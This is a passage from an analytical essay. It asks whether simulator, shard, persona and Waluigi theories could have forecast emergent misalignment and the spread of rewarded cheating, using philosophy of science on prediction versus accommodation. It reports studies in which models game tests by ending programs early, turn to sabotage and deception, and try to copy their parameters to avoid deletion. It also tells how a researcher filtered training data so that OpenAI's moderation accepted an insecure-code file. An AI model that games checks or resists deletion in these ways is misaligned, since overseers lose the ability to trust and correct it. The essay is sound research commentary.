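The curve fits every measurement perfectly and is almost twice too high for the sixth weight. The student could have avoided this without waiting for a sixth measurement. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate a model's predictive accuracy from the data already in hand:

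score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score is better. If the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 centimetres, the curve's better fit raises its score by about 1.9 points relative to the line's. Its three extra parameters lower its score by 3 points, so the line scores higher.

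Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny proposes a theory after seeing the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before proposing hers. If we can calculate both theories' scores, we should compare those and ignore when each theory was proposed. If we don't know how the scientists built their theories, Penny's success can be evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

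The theories of language models are closer to the second case. Their supporters state them mostly in prose, and nobody knows how to count the adjustable parameters in a phrase such as "the sort of character who would give that response". Peter Lipton observed that scientists are imperfect judges of whether their own repairs to a theory fit naturally with the rest of it, so outsiders have reason to be wary when they learn that a theory came after the data.

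However, Dellsén (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if the theory came after them. A researcher who has publicly forecast a result may want it to come out that way. This counts slightly in favour of the insecure-code finding, which came as a surprise. But it concerns whether the data are sound, which other teams can check by repeating the experiment.

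### Could the theory have failed?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks the preference for prediction is really a preference for demanding tests. Under her severity requirement, we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have revealed a flaw if there were one (Mayo, 2024, seminar slides).

Theories stated before a result are often tested more severely by it than theories stated afterwards, but not always. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a theory can't support it, because they had no chance of refuting it. Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students and announces the average. The teacher built the claim from the data, so it was bound to fit them, but it is still extremely well supported because the method would not have produced that number if the average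 were different. Mayo (2014) therefore denies that building a hypothesis to fit the data automatically violates the severity requirement.

The same kind of fit can be worthless when the method would have produced one anyway. In 1959 Leslie Kish discussed a study that compared many details of infants' upbringing, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. If researchers check 400 pairs and chance alone produces a "significant" correlation one time in twenty, they should expect about 20 even if upbringing has no effect. Someone who picks out those 20 and invents a reason for each has not tested anything. Mayo (2025) links the current "statistical crisis" in science to this kind of flexibility, which makes it easy to find impressive but spurious effects.

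Researchers experimenting on a language model can choose among models, training sets, questions and judges, and a theorist can then choose which results to explain. To apply Mayo's requirement, we would need to know how many other results the theorist would have explained just as readily.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of probability and disagree with Mayo about why any of this matters. For them, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by a simple rule:

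odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. It doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis came before the evidence. It also doesn't depend on how many other hypotheses a researcher tried first, and *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), a blog post defending Mayo's approach, gives this as a reason to reject the ratio as a measure of severity.

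Bayesians can still explain what is wrong with a theory that someone has adjusted to fit a result. Suppose theories A and B start out equally probable. A implies that cheating will spread to sabotage. B is compatible with ten outcomes, depending on which extra assumption its supporters adopt, and gives each a probability of one tenth. A model that cheats then commits sabotage. This result was ten times as probable under A, so A is now ten times as probable as B.

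A still comes out ahead by ten to one if a supporter of B adopts the one assumption that makes B imply sabotage. The likelihood ratio between A and this version of B is 1, but this was one of ten equally probable versions, so it started with a tenth of B's probability. Colin Howson made the general point, in support of Keynes, that a theory with an added assumption can't be more probable than the theory without it.

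In practice, someone has to estimate these probabilities, and a supporter who already knows the result can easily choose nine-tenths where the example has one-tenth.

Philosophers call a further difficulty with known facts the problem of old evidence. Once we are certain of a fact, its probability is 1, so the probability of a theory given that fact is the same as the theory's current probability. Taken literally, this means the insecure-code result could not support any theory for a person who already knew about it. Howson proposed using the probabilities that the person would have had without knowing the fact. That avoids the conclusion, but someone then has to work out what a believer in the persona or shard account would have expected in 2024, which a forecast written that year would have recorded.

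### Three questions for any claimed success

These arguments disagree about why timing matters, but they lead to much the same checks.

If a claim is dated before the result, we don't have to worry that the theorist fitted the theory to the outcome, and we don't have to reconstruct what the theorist would have expected. The claim has to be specific enough that a reader could have judged it at the time. If the claim came later, the result can still count as use-novel support, but the theorist has to show that the theory did not depend on the result.

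**Did the result follow from the theory without added assumptions?** Almost every theory needs some added assumptions, as Newton's did, so it matters where they came from. If the theorist had already stated an assumption, or other experiments support it, the theory loses little credit for relying on it. If someone adds an assumption only to explain the result, the theory should get most of the credit only after that assumption leads to a new prediction that an experiment confirms.

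If a theory's supporters would have explained the absence of wider misalignment just as easily, its appearance gives us little reason to believe the theory. Critics have made this complaint about the persona account in particular. The best evidence that the opposite result would have counted against a theory is a statement, made before the experiment, of what the theory ruled out. Without one, we can try to derive the opposite result from the theory's stated principles, as carefully as its supporters derived the actual one, and see whether the argument is noticeably worse.

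A claim can pass one of these checks and fail another. Someone who wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning might have strange side effects was early and right, but almost no result could have proved them wrong. If someone correctly guessed the insecure-code result without giving a reason, they would deserve credit for the forecast, but it would not support any theory.

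## Did anyone record a forecast before the experiments?

The closest thing to a forecast of the insecure-code result is a survey that Evans's team ran after finding the result but before publishing it. The respondents didn't know the result, so their answers show what researchers expected without hindsight.

### The survey

Evans described the survey in the social media thread that announced the result. *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a commentary published soon afterwards, quotes his description. The team showed AI safety researchers a long list that mixed its real findings with other plausible experiments and outcomes, and asked them to judge how surprising or expected each result was. Overall, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

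If anything, this format made the real result look more likely, because people take an outcome more seriously once somebody has written it down. Researchers who were surprised to see it on a list would probably not have thought of it themselves.

However, rating how surprising a result is isn't the same as giving it a probability. Evans's description also omits how many researchers answered and how they rated each item, and by 2026 he was calling the exercise a "little survey". Other researchers have since described it in stronger terms. According to the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), a pre-registered survey of experts "failed to predict this result". Pre-registration fixes a survey's design in advance, but it doesn't turn the answers into forecasts derived from a theory.

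A small survey can't show that nobody expected the result. Even if 20 researchers were chosen at random and none expected it, 14% of the field could still have expected it, because a random sample of 20 would miss all of those people about one time in twenty. The sample could easily have missed the few researchers who thought of language models mainly as simulators of characters. To find out what a theory implied, the team would have had to ask the theory's supporters to work out a prediction from it.

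The most surprising items were also very specific, so someone could have expected a milder spread and still been astonished by the praise for Hitler. One person quoted in the commentary would have expected the model to get worse at everything and perhaps to volunteer to hack things when asked to analyse server code. That is some spread, though much less than the team found. The survey is good evidence that the result surprised most AI safety researchers, but only weak evidence of what any particular theory implied.

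### An accidental discovery

No forecast led the team to run the experiment either. Jan Betley, who trained the model, describes how it came about in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In October 2024 the team had submitted a paper on whether models can describe behaviours they have learned, and wanted to strengthen it with more experiments. One idea was to train a model to write insecure code and test whether it could say so when asked. They had tried this before, but OpenAI's moderation system rejected the training file.

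Betley tried again. He removed examples that looked suspicious, such as code with a variable called "evil_payload", and had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each remaining example would look to a layman. He then looked for the cut-off that kept the most examples while still getting the file accepted. While trying out the trained model, he asked how aligned it was with human values, and it gave itself a much lower rating than the original model gave itself. He says he doesn't know why he asked, since the experiment was about code. His colleague Anna Sztyber suggested asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. They then asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

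Betley lists several points where the team could have missed the effect. It is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so a stricter moderation system might have hidden it. The final wording of the question about humans and AIs produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no misaligned answer. Evans and his co-workers later called the finding "a coincidental discovery" in their conference slides, and added that researchers shouldn't be surprised by their models in this way.

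The effect is easy to miss unless you are looking for it, which explains why nobody reported it earlier, even though developers had been fine-tuning models for years. Its accidental discovery also suggests that no theory had given this team a reason to look. But a theory can imply a result that its supporters never work out, so the accident doesn't count against any theory that does imply this one.

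### People who said they had expected it

Some readers called the result obvious once they had seen it. One argued that the researchers had deliberately trained the model to undermine human interests, so broader misalignment should follow fairly directly. Evans replied that the surveyed researchers had not expected it, and the reader said he disagreed with them. Janus, the pseudonymous writer whose 2022 essay named the simulator account, thought very few people would have expected the result and asked why those who found it unsurprising had never mentioned it before.

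*On Emergent Misalignment* quotes few statements made before the experiments. Colin Fraser said that he had predicted the result and was still surprised. According to the commentary, he had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others in unpredictable ways. This was correct, but it fits so many outcomes that it deserves little credit. Another commenter, Roon, was surprised by how far the behaviour spread but not that it spread, because it had been clear to him that chatbot personas come from characters in the pre-training text. This is the persona account, but he wrote it after the result.

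The commentary also considers an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. This suggests that one small change can affect a model's behaviour across many topics, but it doesn't imply that a model trained on insecure code will start praising Hitler. The insecure-code model also still refused most harmful requests, so its training must have changed something else.

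A better candidate is 2024 research on truthfulness by Joshi and colleagues. They proposed that a model's text reflects a mixture of personas, some more truthful than others, and that the context determines which one the model adopts. They showed that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts can make it more truthful about unrelated facts, as if the training had moved it towards a generally truthful persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* cites this as the earlier persona work most relevant to emergent misalignment.

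Reversed, the argument comes close to predicting the insecure-code result, because it implies that training a model on narrow bad behaviour should move it towards a generally bad persona. Anyone could have made this argument in 2024, but OpenAI's researchers made the connection in June 2025, four months after the result. A forecaster who simply reversed the truthfulness finding would also have expected the model to make more false statements, but not to express a wish to enslave humanity.

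Evans still knew of no theory that had predicted the result when Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on 30 June and 1 July 2026. A forecast could exist without his knowing about it, but his team had published 16 months earlier, and anyone with a dated forecast would have had good reason to show it to him. His statement is therefore better evidence against the existence of a well-known, specific forecast than of an obscure or vague one.

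### From insecure code to cheating

After February 2025, it was much easier to argue that cheating would spread into wider misalignment, even without a theory of what a language model is. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had just produced broad misalignment, so training on another, such as cheating on programming tests, might do the same.

Researchers had already studied a weaker version of the question, whether models trained to cheat on some tasks would cheat on others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* cites 2024 work in which Denison and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on obvious ways of gaming a task, and the models went on to game other tasks in subtler ways. Another 2024 study found that models trained to cheat also cheated on new tasks. The insecure-code result made it reasonable to ask whether such training could lead to sabotage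 and deception as well.

In June 2025, five months before Anthropic published its stronger result, OpenAI's researchers asked whether rewarded cheating spreads into wider misalignment. They called this a "natural question" raised by the insecure-code experiment and devoted the first appendix of their paper to it. They published the question and their results together, without saying what they had expected to find. Cheating led to more deception but no misalignment on their main test. They warned that models which learn to cheat undetected "may" generalise to a broader range of misbehaviour, but gave no probability.

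Other findings by OpenAI's researchers could have supported a firmer forecast. When they fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, the internal feature they associate with toxic characters became more active with only 5% bad examples, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment. The scores rose only with larger shares of bad examples. The same feature also became more active in the cheating GPT-4o, which the researchers called suggestive evidence of an "early warning". They could have forecast that more cheating, or more realistic cheating, would produce misalignment that ordinary tests could detect, but they did not.

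The next relevant study gave a reason to expect the opposite. In August 2025 Taylor, Chua and colleagues summarised their *School of Reward Hacks* experiment in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 1,073 conversations covering 35 kinds of task, after removing examples in which the assistant lied or gave dangerous advice. The trained model still wrote that AIs should rule over humans, and it tried to copy its parameters to avoid deletion.

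GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned when Taylor and colleagues trained it on the wider mixture, which included poems written to game their grading, but not when they trained it on the coding examples alone. They took this as some evidence that reinforcement learning on coding tasks "may avoid triggering broader misalignment", though they expected developers to keep training on other kinds of task. Three months later, Anthropic found broad misalignment in an experiment that also used coding tasks.

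Anthropic's result doesn't show that Taylor and colleagues were wrong, because the two experiments differed. Taylor and colleagues trained on finished examples, while Anthropic used reinforcement learning and told its model about the cheats first. When Yudelson and Ivanov trained models in 2026 almost entirely on software tasks, without describing the cheats, they found essentially no wider misalignment. Still, Taylor and colleagues' finding shows that extrapolating from the February paper was less certain than it may look now. That paper alone gave readers a simple reason to expect cheating to spread, but anyone who had also read the two later studies had reasons to expect a weak effect, or none at all in models trained only on code.

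A forecast of Anthropic's result made in October 2025 would therefore have deserved some credit, but mostly for the forecaster's judgement, since supporters of every theory had read the same February paper and could have extrapolated from it. The forecast would have counted in favour of a theory only if the forecaster had used that theory to predict something that couldn't be extrapolated from the paper, such as which models would resist the effect.

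### Did anyone give a probability?

Three brief searches of Manifold and Metaculus, two websites where people publish probabilities for future events, found no question about whether cheating would spread to other misbehaviour. The searches didn't cover forum comments, most paper appendices, or predictions that researchers made privately inside companies, so they could have missed a forecast.

Finding no forecast in these searches makes it slightly less likely that one exists. If the chance that a public forecast exists was 50% before searching, and searches like these would find an existing one 30% of the time, then finding nothing lowers that chance to about 41%.

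Researchers chose to test for sabotage and other misbehaviour after teaching models to cheat, so they must have thought those outcomes were possible. But we can't infer how likely they thought the outcomes were, because researchers also test for unlikely outcomes that would be serious.

People did make forecasts about follow-ups to the insecure-code experiment. The commentary *On Emergent Misalignment* describes asking Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, about experiments that nobody had yet reported. Claude gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, and in April 2025 Evans announced that it did. This result helps distinguish between the explanations, because an effect that was only a by-product of safety training should not appear in a base model. But this is a single forecast by an AI model that already knew the main result, and the commentary doesn't report a theory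 behind the 85%.

Janus predicted that a weaker model would show a shallower effect and that a stronger model of roughly the same kind would show a stronger one. Janus had not read the paper, which already contained weak results for weaker models, so only the prediction about stronger models was a forecast of something unknown. That prediction was right for GPT-4.1, which was more misaligned than GPT-4o after the same training. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then fine-tuned nine smaller models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found only a weak tendency for larger models to become more misaligned (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

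A commenter on that work also recorded several predictions, including that base models would need many fewer training steps before they began to give misaligned answers. Evans had already presented early signs of this in his April talk. The commenter may not have known that, but someone who read only the prediction would assume the result was still unknown. Checking such a claim requires finding when the result first became public, which may be before the paper came out.

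### How hard are these forecasts now?

By September 2026 researchers had begun to test forecasters systematically. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 5,000 questions about the effects of fine-tuning a given model on a given set of examples. For each question, forecasters predict whether one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery or cheating, would increase by a statistically significant amount, and by more than harmless training would cause in that model. The researchers ran the training themselves, so they knew the answers. They held back the five most capable models and some of the data sets to test forecasters on new cases.

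When asked directly, the leading AI models did about as well as a coin toss. In a test where half the cases were increases and half were not, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Both models appeared long after the insecure-code result, so they had very probably learned in training that narrow faults can spread, but this did not enable them to predict when that would happen.

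Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into two steps. First, an AI model reads a sample of the training examples and rates how strongly they push towards the behaviour in question and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind. A statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the behaviour appeared after other training runs and how often the target model showed it before training. This system was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test.

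They also scored forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an increase as 1 and no increase as 0, so lower scores are better. About 22% of the test cases were increases, and answering "22%" every time would score about 0.17. Their system did modestly better, scoring 0.134.

The formula relies almost entirely on the rating of how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues included that rating because earlier research had linked emergent misalignment to a broadly misaligned persona. The persona idea was therefore of some use in forecasting, although someone who had never heard of personas might also expect data that look bad in many ways to do more damage. The benchmark measures behaviour with multiple-choice questions and covers only fine-tuning on examples, so it doesn't show how well anyone could forecast the effects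 of cheating learned through reinforcement learning.

### The order of events

The table compares the dates of the main theory statements and experiments with those of the two results the theories are meant to explain, the insecure-code result of February 2025 and Anthropic's cheating result of November 2025.

| Date | Type | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Theory | Early statements of the simulator account, shard theory and Cotra's version of the training-gaming account | Before both results |
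| 2024 | Theory and experiment | Joshi and colleagues link truthfulness to personas and find that it spreads between unrelated facts | Before both |
| 2024 | Experiment | Denison and colleagues find that obvious cheating leads to subtler cheating | Before both |
| By February 2025 | Survey | AI safety researchers rate the unpublished insecure-code findings as highly surprising | Before publication of either |
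| February 2025 | Experiment | Betley and colleagues publish the insecure-code result | First result |
| June 2025 | Theory and experiment | OpenAI publishes a persona explanation and finds that cheating increases deception but not its main misalignment score | After insecure code, before Anthropic's cheating result |
| August 2025 | Experiment | Taylor and colleagues find misalignment after varied cheating but not after cheating on code alone | After insecure code, before Anthropic's cheating result |
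| November 2025 | Experiment | Anthropic reports broad misalignment after a Claude model learns to cheat | Second result |
| February 2026 | Theory | Marks and colleagues publish the persona selection model | After both |
| March 2026 | Experiment | Golechha and colleagues find inconsistent misalignment in open models | After both |
| 2026 | Experiment | Yudelson and Ivanov find almost none without describing the cheats first | After both |

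The persona selection model came out three months after the cheating result and a year after the insecure-code result, so it predicted neither. The general idea that a language model draws on personas from its training text is older than both results.

OpenAI's June 2025 explanation, an earlier version of the persona account, falls between the two results. Applied to cheating, it gives a reason to expect the broad misalignment that Anthropic found. But OpenAI had just trained two models to cheat, and neither became misaligned on its main test, so a reader that summer could have used the paper to argue for either outcome.

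## What did simulator and shard theorists say before 2025?

Simulator theory and shard theory may have implied that rewarded cheating spreads into wider misalignment, even though nobody recorded a forecast. Their main early texts date from 2022 to early 2024, so nobody could have fitted them to the insecure-code result. Could a reader have concluded from these texts that a model rewarded for cheating will also lie, commit sabotage or turn against people, and how much would the reader have had to add?

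### Working out who wrote a text

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, Janus argued that a model trained only to predict text can write the words of an agent with any aim, so we can't infer its characters' aims from how well it predicts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that this principle "seems basically right".

The principle explains how a model can write a villain's lines, but not when training would make it write them unasked. Janus contrasted prediction with reinforcement learning, and left open how far models would depart from simulation once developers had modified them with human feedback. An explanation of rewarded cheating has to answer that question. The essay came early enough to count as a prediction, but neither the spread of cheating nor its absence would have contradicted anything in it.

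*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) made a related idea more exact. People's beliefs, desires and intentions shape what they write, so a model that represents these can better predict their next words. Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, including any contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles, without labels showing who wrote each one.

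Each of the three types of author appeared in about a third of the articles the model then wrote. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first type of author, the model produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

Andreas also considered the phrase "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it, a model has to predict what else a person with this odd belief would think. This part of the paper's argument is the closest to emergent misalignment, because the model has to infer the rest of an author's mind from one strange fact about them. If the strange fact is a security flaw hidden in a beginner's program, the model should expect other bad behaviour from the same author.

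In Andreas's examples, the clues about the author are in the text that the model is continuing, but Betley and colleagues asked their questions in new conversations that contained none of the insecure code. Applying Andreas's account to their result requires assuming that training on such code changes the model's starting probabilities for who is speaking. Researchers could have tested this assumption on the encyclopedia in 2022 by training the model a little further on a few statements by one of its authors and checking whether it then wrote more of that author's other statements. Andreas therefore described a precise mechanism two years before Betley and colleagues' result, but made no prediction about fine-tuning or reward.

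### What reward does to a text predictor

In a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed Janus's essay and addressed the missing step. He thought that ChatGPT was still a simulator after its training, and that rewards and punishments only determined which character it simulated. He had previously assumed that the training turned a simulator into something else, such as a machine that answers questions. On his new view, a model will simulate good characters if developers punish it for simulating bad ones, and it will say that it is Darth Vader if they reward it for saying so.

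This comes close to the later persona account, and it implies that rewarding bad characters would produce bad characters. But rewarding a model for being Darth Vader rewards the whole character, whereas the experiments rewarded one kind of act. Alexander didn't discuss how much of a character a model would take on if it were rewarded for a single act.

Hubinger and colleagues described this more generally, comparing a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into training data. The model treats a prompt as text that exists and infers what state of the world would most probably have produced it, which the researchers call conditioning. They said fine-tuning can also condition a model, as can reinforcement learning that penalises the model for straying too far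 from its original behaviour.

For that kind of reinforcement learning, there is a known formula for the best possible result:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / *β*) / *Z*

Here *β* sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities for that request add up to 1. If cheating earns a reward and everything else earns nothing, a large reward makes the trained model behave as the original model did in the cases where it cheated.

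Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the original model writes code as one of three characters.

| Character | Share of attempts before training | How often this character cheats | Share of cheating attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious programmer | 90% | 1% | 18% |
| Corner-cutter | 9% | 40% | 72% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 50% | 10% |

Rewarding cheating makes the saboteur ten times as common, though most of the cheating still comes from the lazy corner-cutter. A forecaster using these numbers would expect a lot more corner-cutting and a little sabotage, much like what OpenAI found in o3-mini. But if corner-cutters cheat only 5% of the time and saboteurs 90%, the saboteur's share becomes 40%. No early simulator text explained how to estimate these numbers, so someone who already knew the result could choose whichever set fitted it.

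Hubinger and colleagues knew that these inferences are hard to foresee. They imagined a model that reads that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. The model might infer that he wanted to go home to his family if it has little information about him, but that there had been an earthquake if its information includes that he grew up in the Bay Area.

A more basic limitation is that the formula applies to each request separately. When a user asks for something to do on a dull afternoon, no answer gets more reward than any other, so the formula leaves the model's answers unchanged. By itself, it implies that cheating on programming tests won't spread at all. The spread has to come from something else, such as a single estimate of the assistant's character that the model uses for every request. *Conditioning Predictive Models* provides most of what the later explanation needs, but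 not this assumption. The main danger it describes is that a model might start predicting the output of a malign AI, which is broader than a bad habit learned in training.

They also wrote that they weren't sure prediction was the best way to think about models trained on human feedback. By 2025 this had become a common objection to the simulator view. Critics agreed that the view describes base models well but thought it explained the effects of post-training poorly. Developers were using far more reinforcement learning than before, and critics expected this to create new mechanisms in the model as well as select from what was already there. An assistant that recommends a restaurant may be using what it knows about restaurants, without predicting what a helpful AI would say. Defenders replied that nobody could yet see inside a model well enough to tell, and that any new mechanisms might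 be built from characters the model had already learned.

Later experiments partly support each side. Yudelson and Ivanov's models became misaligned when they imitated bad examples but not when they learned to cheat through reward, as the critics might expect. However, OpenAI made o3-mini broadly misaligned by rewarding it for insecure code, so reward can change more than isolated skills. A simulator theorist could accept both results, but the early texts don't explain why reward sometimes changes the character and sometimes doesn't.

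### The Waluigi effect

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published in March 2023, Nardo claimed that after developers train a model to have a good property, it becomes easier to get the model to show the exact opposite. The effect is named after Luigi's wicked counterpart in Nintendo's video games.

One of Nardo's reasons is that once a character has been described, its evil twin takes little extra information to describe. A character might be quite polite (+0.8), not at all racist (−0.7) and slightly honest (−0.2 for deceit). The traits are complicated ideas, but the numbers attached to them are simple. Training a model to be a particular good assistant already picks out the relevant traits, so getting the evil twin only requires reversing the signs. Nardo added that fiction is full of such twins, and that a rule often appears in a text because somebody is about to break it.

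This is the early simulator idea that best fits the breadth of emergent misalignment. The insecure-code model gave dangerous advice, praised Nazis and called for enslaving humanity. These behaviors seem to have little in common except that a good assistant would do none of them. If all the signs reverse together, a small change could produce all of these behaviors.

But the essay doesn't explain why they would reverse together. If rewarded cheating changes only the number for deceit, the model will lie more and remain polite. That is closer to what happened to o3-mini than to what happened to the insecure-code model. The argument about information also works in both directions, since a model trained to be a villain would have picked out the same traits and should be easy to turn into a hero. A commenter on the essay pointed out that stories aren't symmetrical, because apparent heroes turn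 out to be villains more often than the reverse. This helps, but it relies on facts about fiction rather than on the signs.

Another difficulty is that Nardo started from a model that developers had trained to be good, whereas Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model without that training. This result doesn't refute Nardo's idea, because a base model may have learned about good assistants from the text it was trained on. But it does show that the effect doesn't depend on the kind of training Nardo derived it from.

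Nardo also conjectured that long conversations would tend to end with the evil twin, because politeness never rules out a villain, who may be pretending, but a single cruel remark rules out the polite character for good. Commenters found a mistake in this. If the good character always says A, the bad one says A or B with equal probability, and both start out equally likely, then each A doubles the odds in favour of the good character. As the conversation goes on, the chance that a B has appeared approaches only 50%.

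Another commenter defended part of the argument by pointing out that a model can take account of only a limited amount of text. If that limit is the last ten remarks, the probability of the bad character never falls below 1 in 1,025, so the bad character should appear eventually. If that character then says B every time, the model stays stuck with it. Nardo accepted that this wasn't inevitable, since a model could also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

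Nardo argued that training on human feedback would not remove deceitful characters, because they behave well when they are watched and so earn the same rewards as honest ones. A commenter replied that this might explain why such characters survive, but that they would become stronger only if training somehow favoured them over the honest ones.

Rewarded cheating offers such a path, because a dishonest character earns full marks on a task that an honest one fails. Nardo could have made that argument in 2023, but was writing about training that rewards good behaviour and prompts that make a model misbehave. The essay contains a good idea about why misalignment might be broad and a conjecture that Nardo had to weaken during the discussion, but it doesn't predict what happens when a model is trained to do one bad thing.

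### A closer warning from January 2024

Roger Dearnaley's post *Goodbye, Shoggoth* is the early simulator text that comes closest to discussing rewarded cheating. Dearnaley compared a base model to a stage that produces mechanical actors to suit the current play. In this analogy, fine-tuning on examples adds a puppeteer. If Stephen King wrote all the assistant's replies in the training set, the model would produce different assistants in different conversations, but they would all resemble King in some way.

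Dearnaley argued that reinforcement learning makes the puppeteer much harder to predict. The base model has already learned about flattery, false confidence and every other form of manipulation from human writing, including the writing of psychopaths and the speech of fictional villains. During training, it will sometimes produce an assistant who tries one of these tricks on the person or model scoring the answers. If the trick raises the score, training produces more assistants like that. The result could be "a psychopath portraying a helpful assistant".

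This is the path Nardo's commenter had asked for. It requires the model to try a trick in training and the trick to fool the scorer, and both conditions hold when a model cheats on a programming test. Dearnaley has since cited this passage as proof that emergent misalignment was obvious a year in advance.

The passage is early and about reward, but not very specific. The psychopath is one of several possible outcomes, along with a flatterer, something "more alien", and a mixture of them. Dearnaley's evidence was that GPT-4 and Claude 2 flattered users and sounded overconfident. Human scorers probably rewarded those habits directly, so they don't show one bad habit turning into another. He called the danger a significant risk but gave no probabilities, so a model that learned to cheat and changed in no other way wouldn't have proved him wrong. He deserves credit for seeing the danger in rewarding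 successful tricks, but much less for predicting that a model that fools a test script will go on to sabotage safety research.

The same post makes a bolder claim, which did less well. Dearnaley argued that a model that only pretends to be good during training would gradually become good, because it would have no use for its secret goal and training would slowly remove it. Researchers soon tested this in a paper on "sleeper agents", which are models with hidden bad behaviour. By Dearnaley's own account, they detected no such decay at the one setting they tried, though he suggested it might just be too slow to notice. Still, it is clear what result would count against this claim, which isn't true of his warning about reward.

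### How shard theory treats a rewarded cheat

Shard theorists started from reinforcement learning, so unlike simulator theorists, they didn't have to extend a theory of prediction to cover reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner (not the Turner who co-wrote *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*) disputed many researchers' assumption that a model trained by reward would come to want reward. He argued that reward only determines which computations training strengthens, and that the model doesn't necessarily see or think about it.

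The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning shows what this means. In its simplest form, after each attempt:

change in parameters = *η* × *A* × *g*(attempt)

Here *η* is a small step size, *A* is how much better than average the attempt scored, and *g*(attempt) is the direction to move the parameters to make that attempt more likely. The formula has no term for what the model wants or whether the developers would have approved of the attempt.

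In *The shard theory of human values*, also from 2022, Pope and Turner explained how drives could grow out of such changes. A baby happens to drink some juice, and the sugar triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever led to the drink, such as reaching for juice in front of the baby. Later the baby learns that things still exist when it can't see them. It then turns round, sees juice behind it and drinks. Now the reward also strengthens turning round when the baby believes there is juice behind it, so the reflex begins to turn into a drive that can guide plans.

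The same steps apply to the route-finding task, in which a model can end the program before the tests begin.

1. The model tries many approaches, and a few of them happen to end the program early. These get full marks, while most of the honest attempts fail.
2. Training strengthens everything that contributed to the successful attempts. This could include recognising the test script, remembering how to end a program, and a general willingness to pass off unfinished work as finished.
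3. These computations are now more active on the next task, so the model cheats more often and earns more reward for it.
4. Later, the model meets a situation that has nothing to do with programming tests. Its behaviour there changes if the new situation activates some of the same computations.

The last step decides whether the cheating spreads, and we can write it down too. For a small change in the parameters, the effect on some other behaviour, such as sabotage, is approximately:

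change in log-probability of sabotage = *η* × *A* × (*g*(cheat) · *g*(sabotage))

The dot product measures how far the two directions agree. If making cheating more likely moves the parameters in much the same direction as making sabotage more likely, rewarding cheating also makes sabotage more likely. Sabotage stays as rare as it was if the directions are unrelated, and becomes rarer if they are opposed.

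Shard theory doesn't predict whether rewarded cheating will produce a narrow drive or a broad one. If the reward mostly strengthens knowledge of particular tricks, the drive is narrow and appears only around tests. Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS 120B, which learned to cheat and changed little else, would be an example. If the reward mostly strengthens a willingness to deceive, the drive is broad, as in Anthropic's Claude model. The juice story is consistent with both, since the baby's drive starts out narrow and becomes broader. A forecaster would need to know which computations a reward will strengthen on a given set of training tasks, and neither of the 2022 essays gives a way to work that out.

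Shard theory's emphasis on context fits Dubiński and colleagues' finding that training on poisoned fish recipes led to bad answers about a fishing trip but not about a road trip. Nobody had to adjust the theory to fit that result, so it counts as use-novel support. But simulator theorists also expect behaviour to depend on the preceding text, so the result doesn't favour either theory.

Turner's essay makes a bolder claim, that models trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value reward for its own sake above everything else. Anthropic's cheating model wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted as much reward as possible, and the Claude model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained concentrated on satisfying its grader. These results count against Turner's claim as a general rule, though a model can write that it wants reward even if reward doesn't drive most of its behaviour.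 The claim was about what a trained model would want, not whether a model rewarded for one bad habit would pick up others.

### The forecast that shard theorists do claim

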